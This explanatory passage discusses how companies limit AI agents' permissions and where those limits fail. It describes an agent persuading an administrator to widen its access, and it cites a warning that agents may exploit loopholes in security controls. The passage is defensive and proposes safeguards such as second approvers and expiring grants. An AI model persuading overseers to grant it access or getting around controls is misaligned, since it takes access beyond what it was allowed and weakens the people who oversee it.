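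The people who set the limits are another weak point. An administrator might ask the AI assistant why it keeps failing to finish a task, and the assistant might answer that it needs wider permissions. That would often be true, so a false answer would be hard to recognise. If one administrator sets the limits for fifty employees, persuading that person could remove the limits for all of them.

An agent that can't change its own permissions can still persuade an administrator to change them. To limit this risk, a company can require a second administrator to agree, have someone with no control over access review the changes, and make every extension of access expire after a day. Expiry may be the most dependable, since it reverses a bad decision even if nobody discovers the mistake.

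Employees also find ways around limits that make their work harder. They may share logins, keep private copies of records or ask for permanent exemptions. Similarly, nearly half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that agents may also find loopholes or exploit weaknesses in security controls while pursuing a task. A limit written only into an agent's instructions is therefore much weaker than one enforced by a separate system.

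Very tight limits can fail without anyone breaking a rule. In the example with customer records, an employee limited to 10 records would make 4,400 requests for access a year. The administrator handling them would probably start approving them without checking, and the employee could then open almost any of the 10,000 records after a short wait. A company can test for this by occasionally planting a request that the administrator should refuse.
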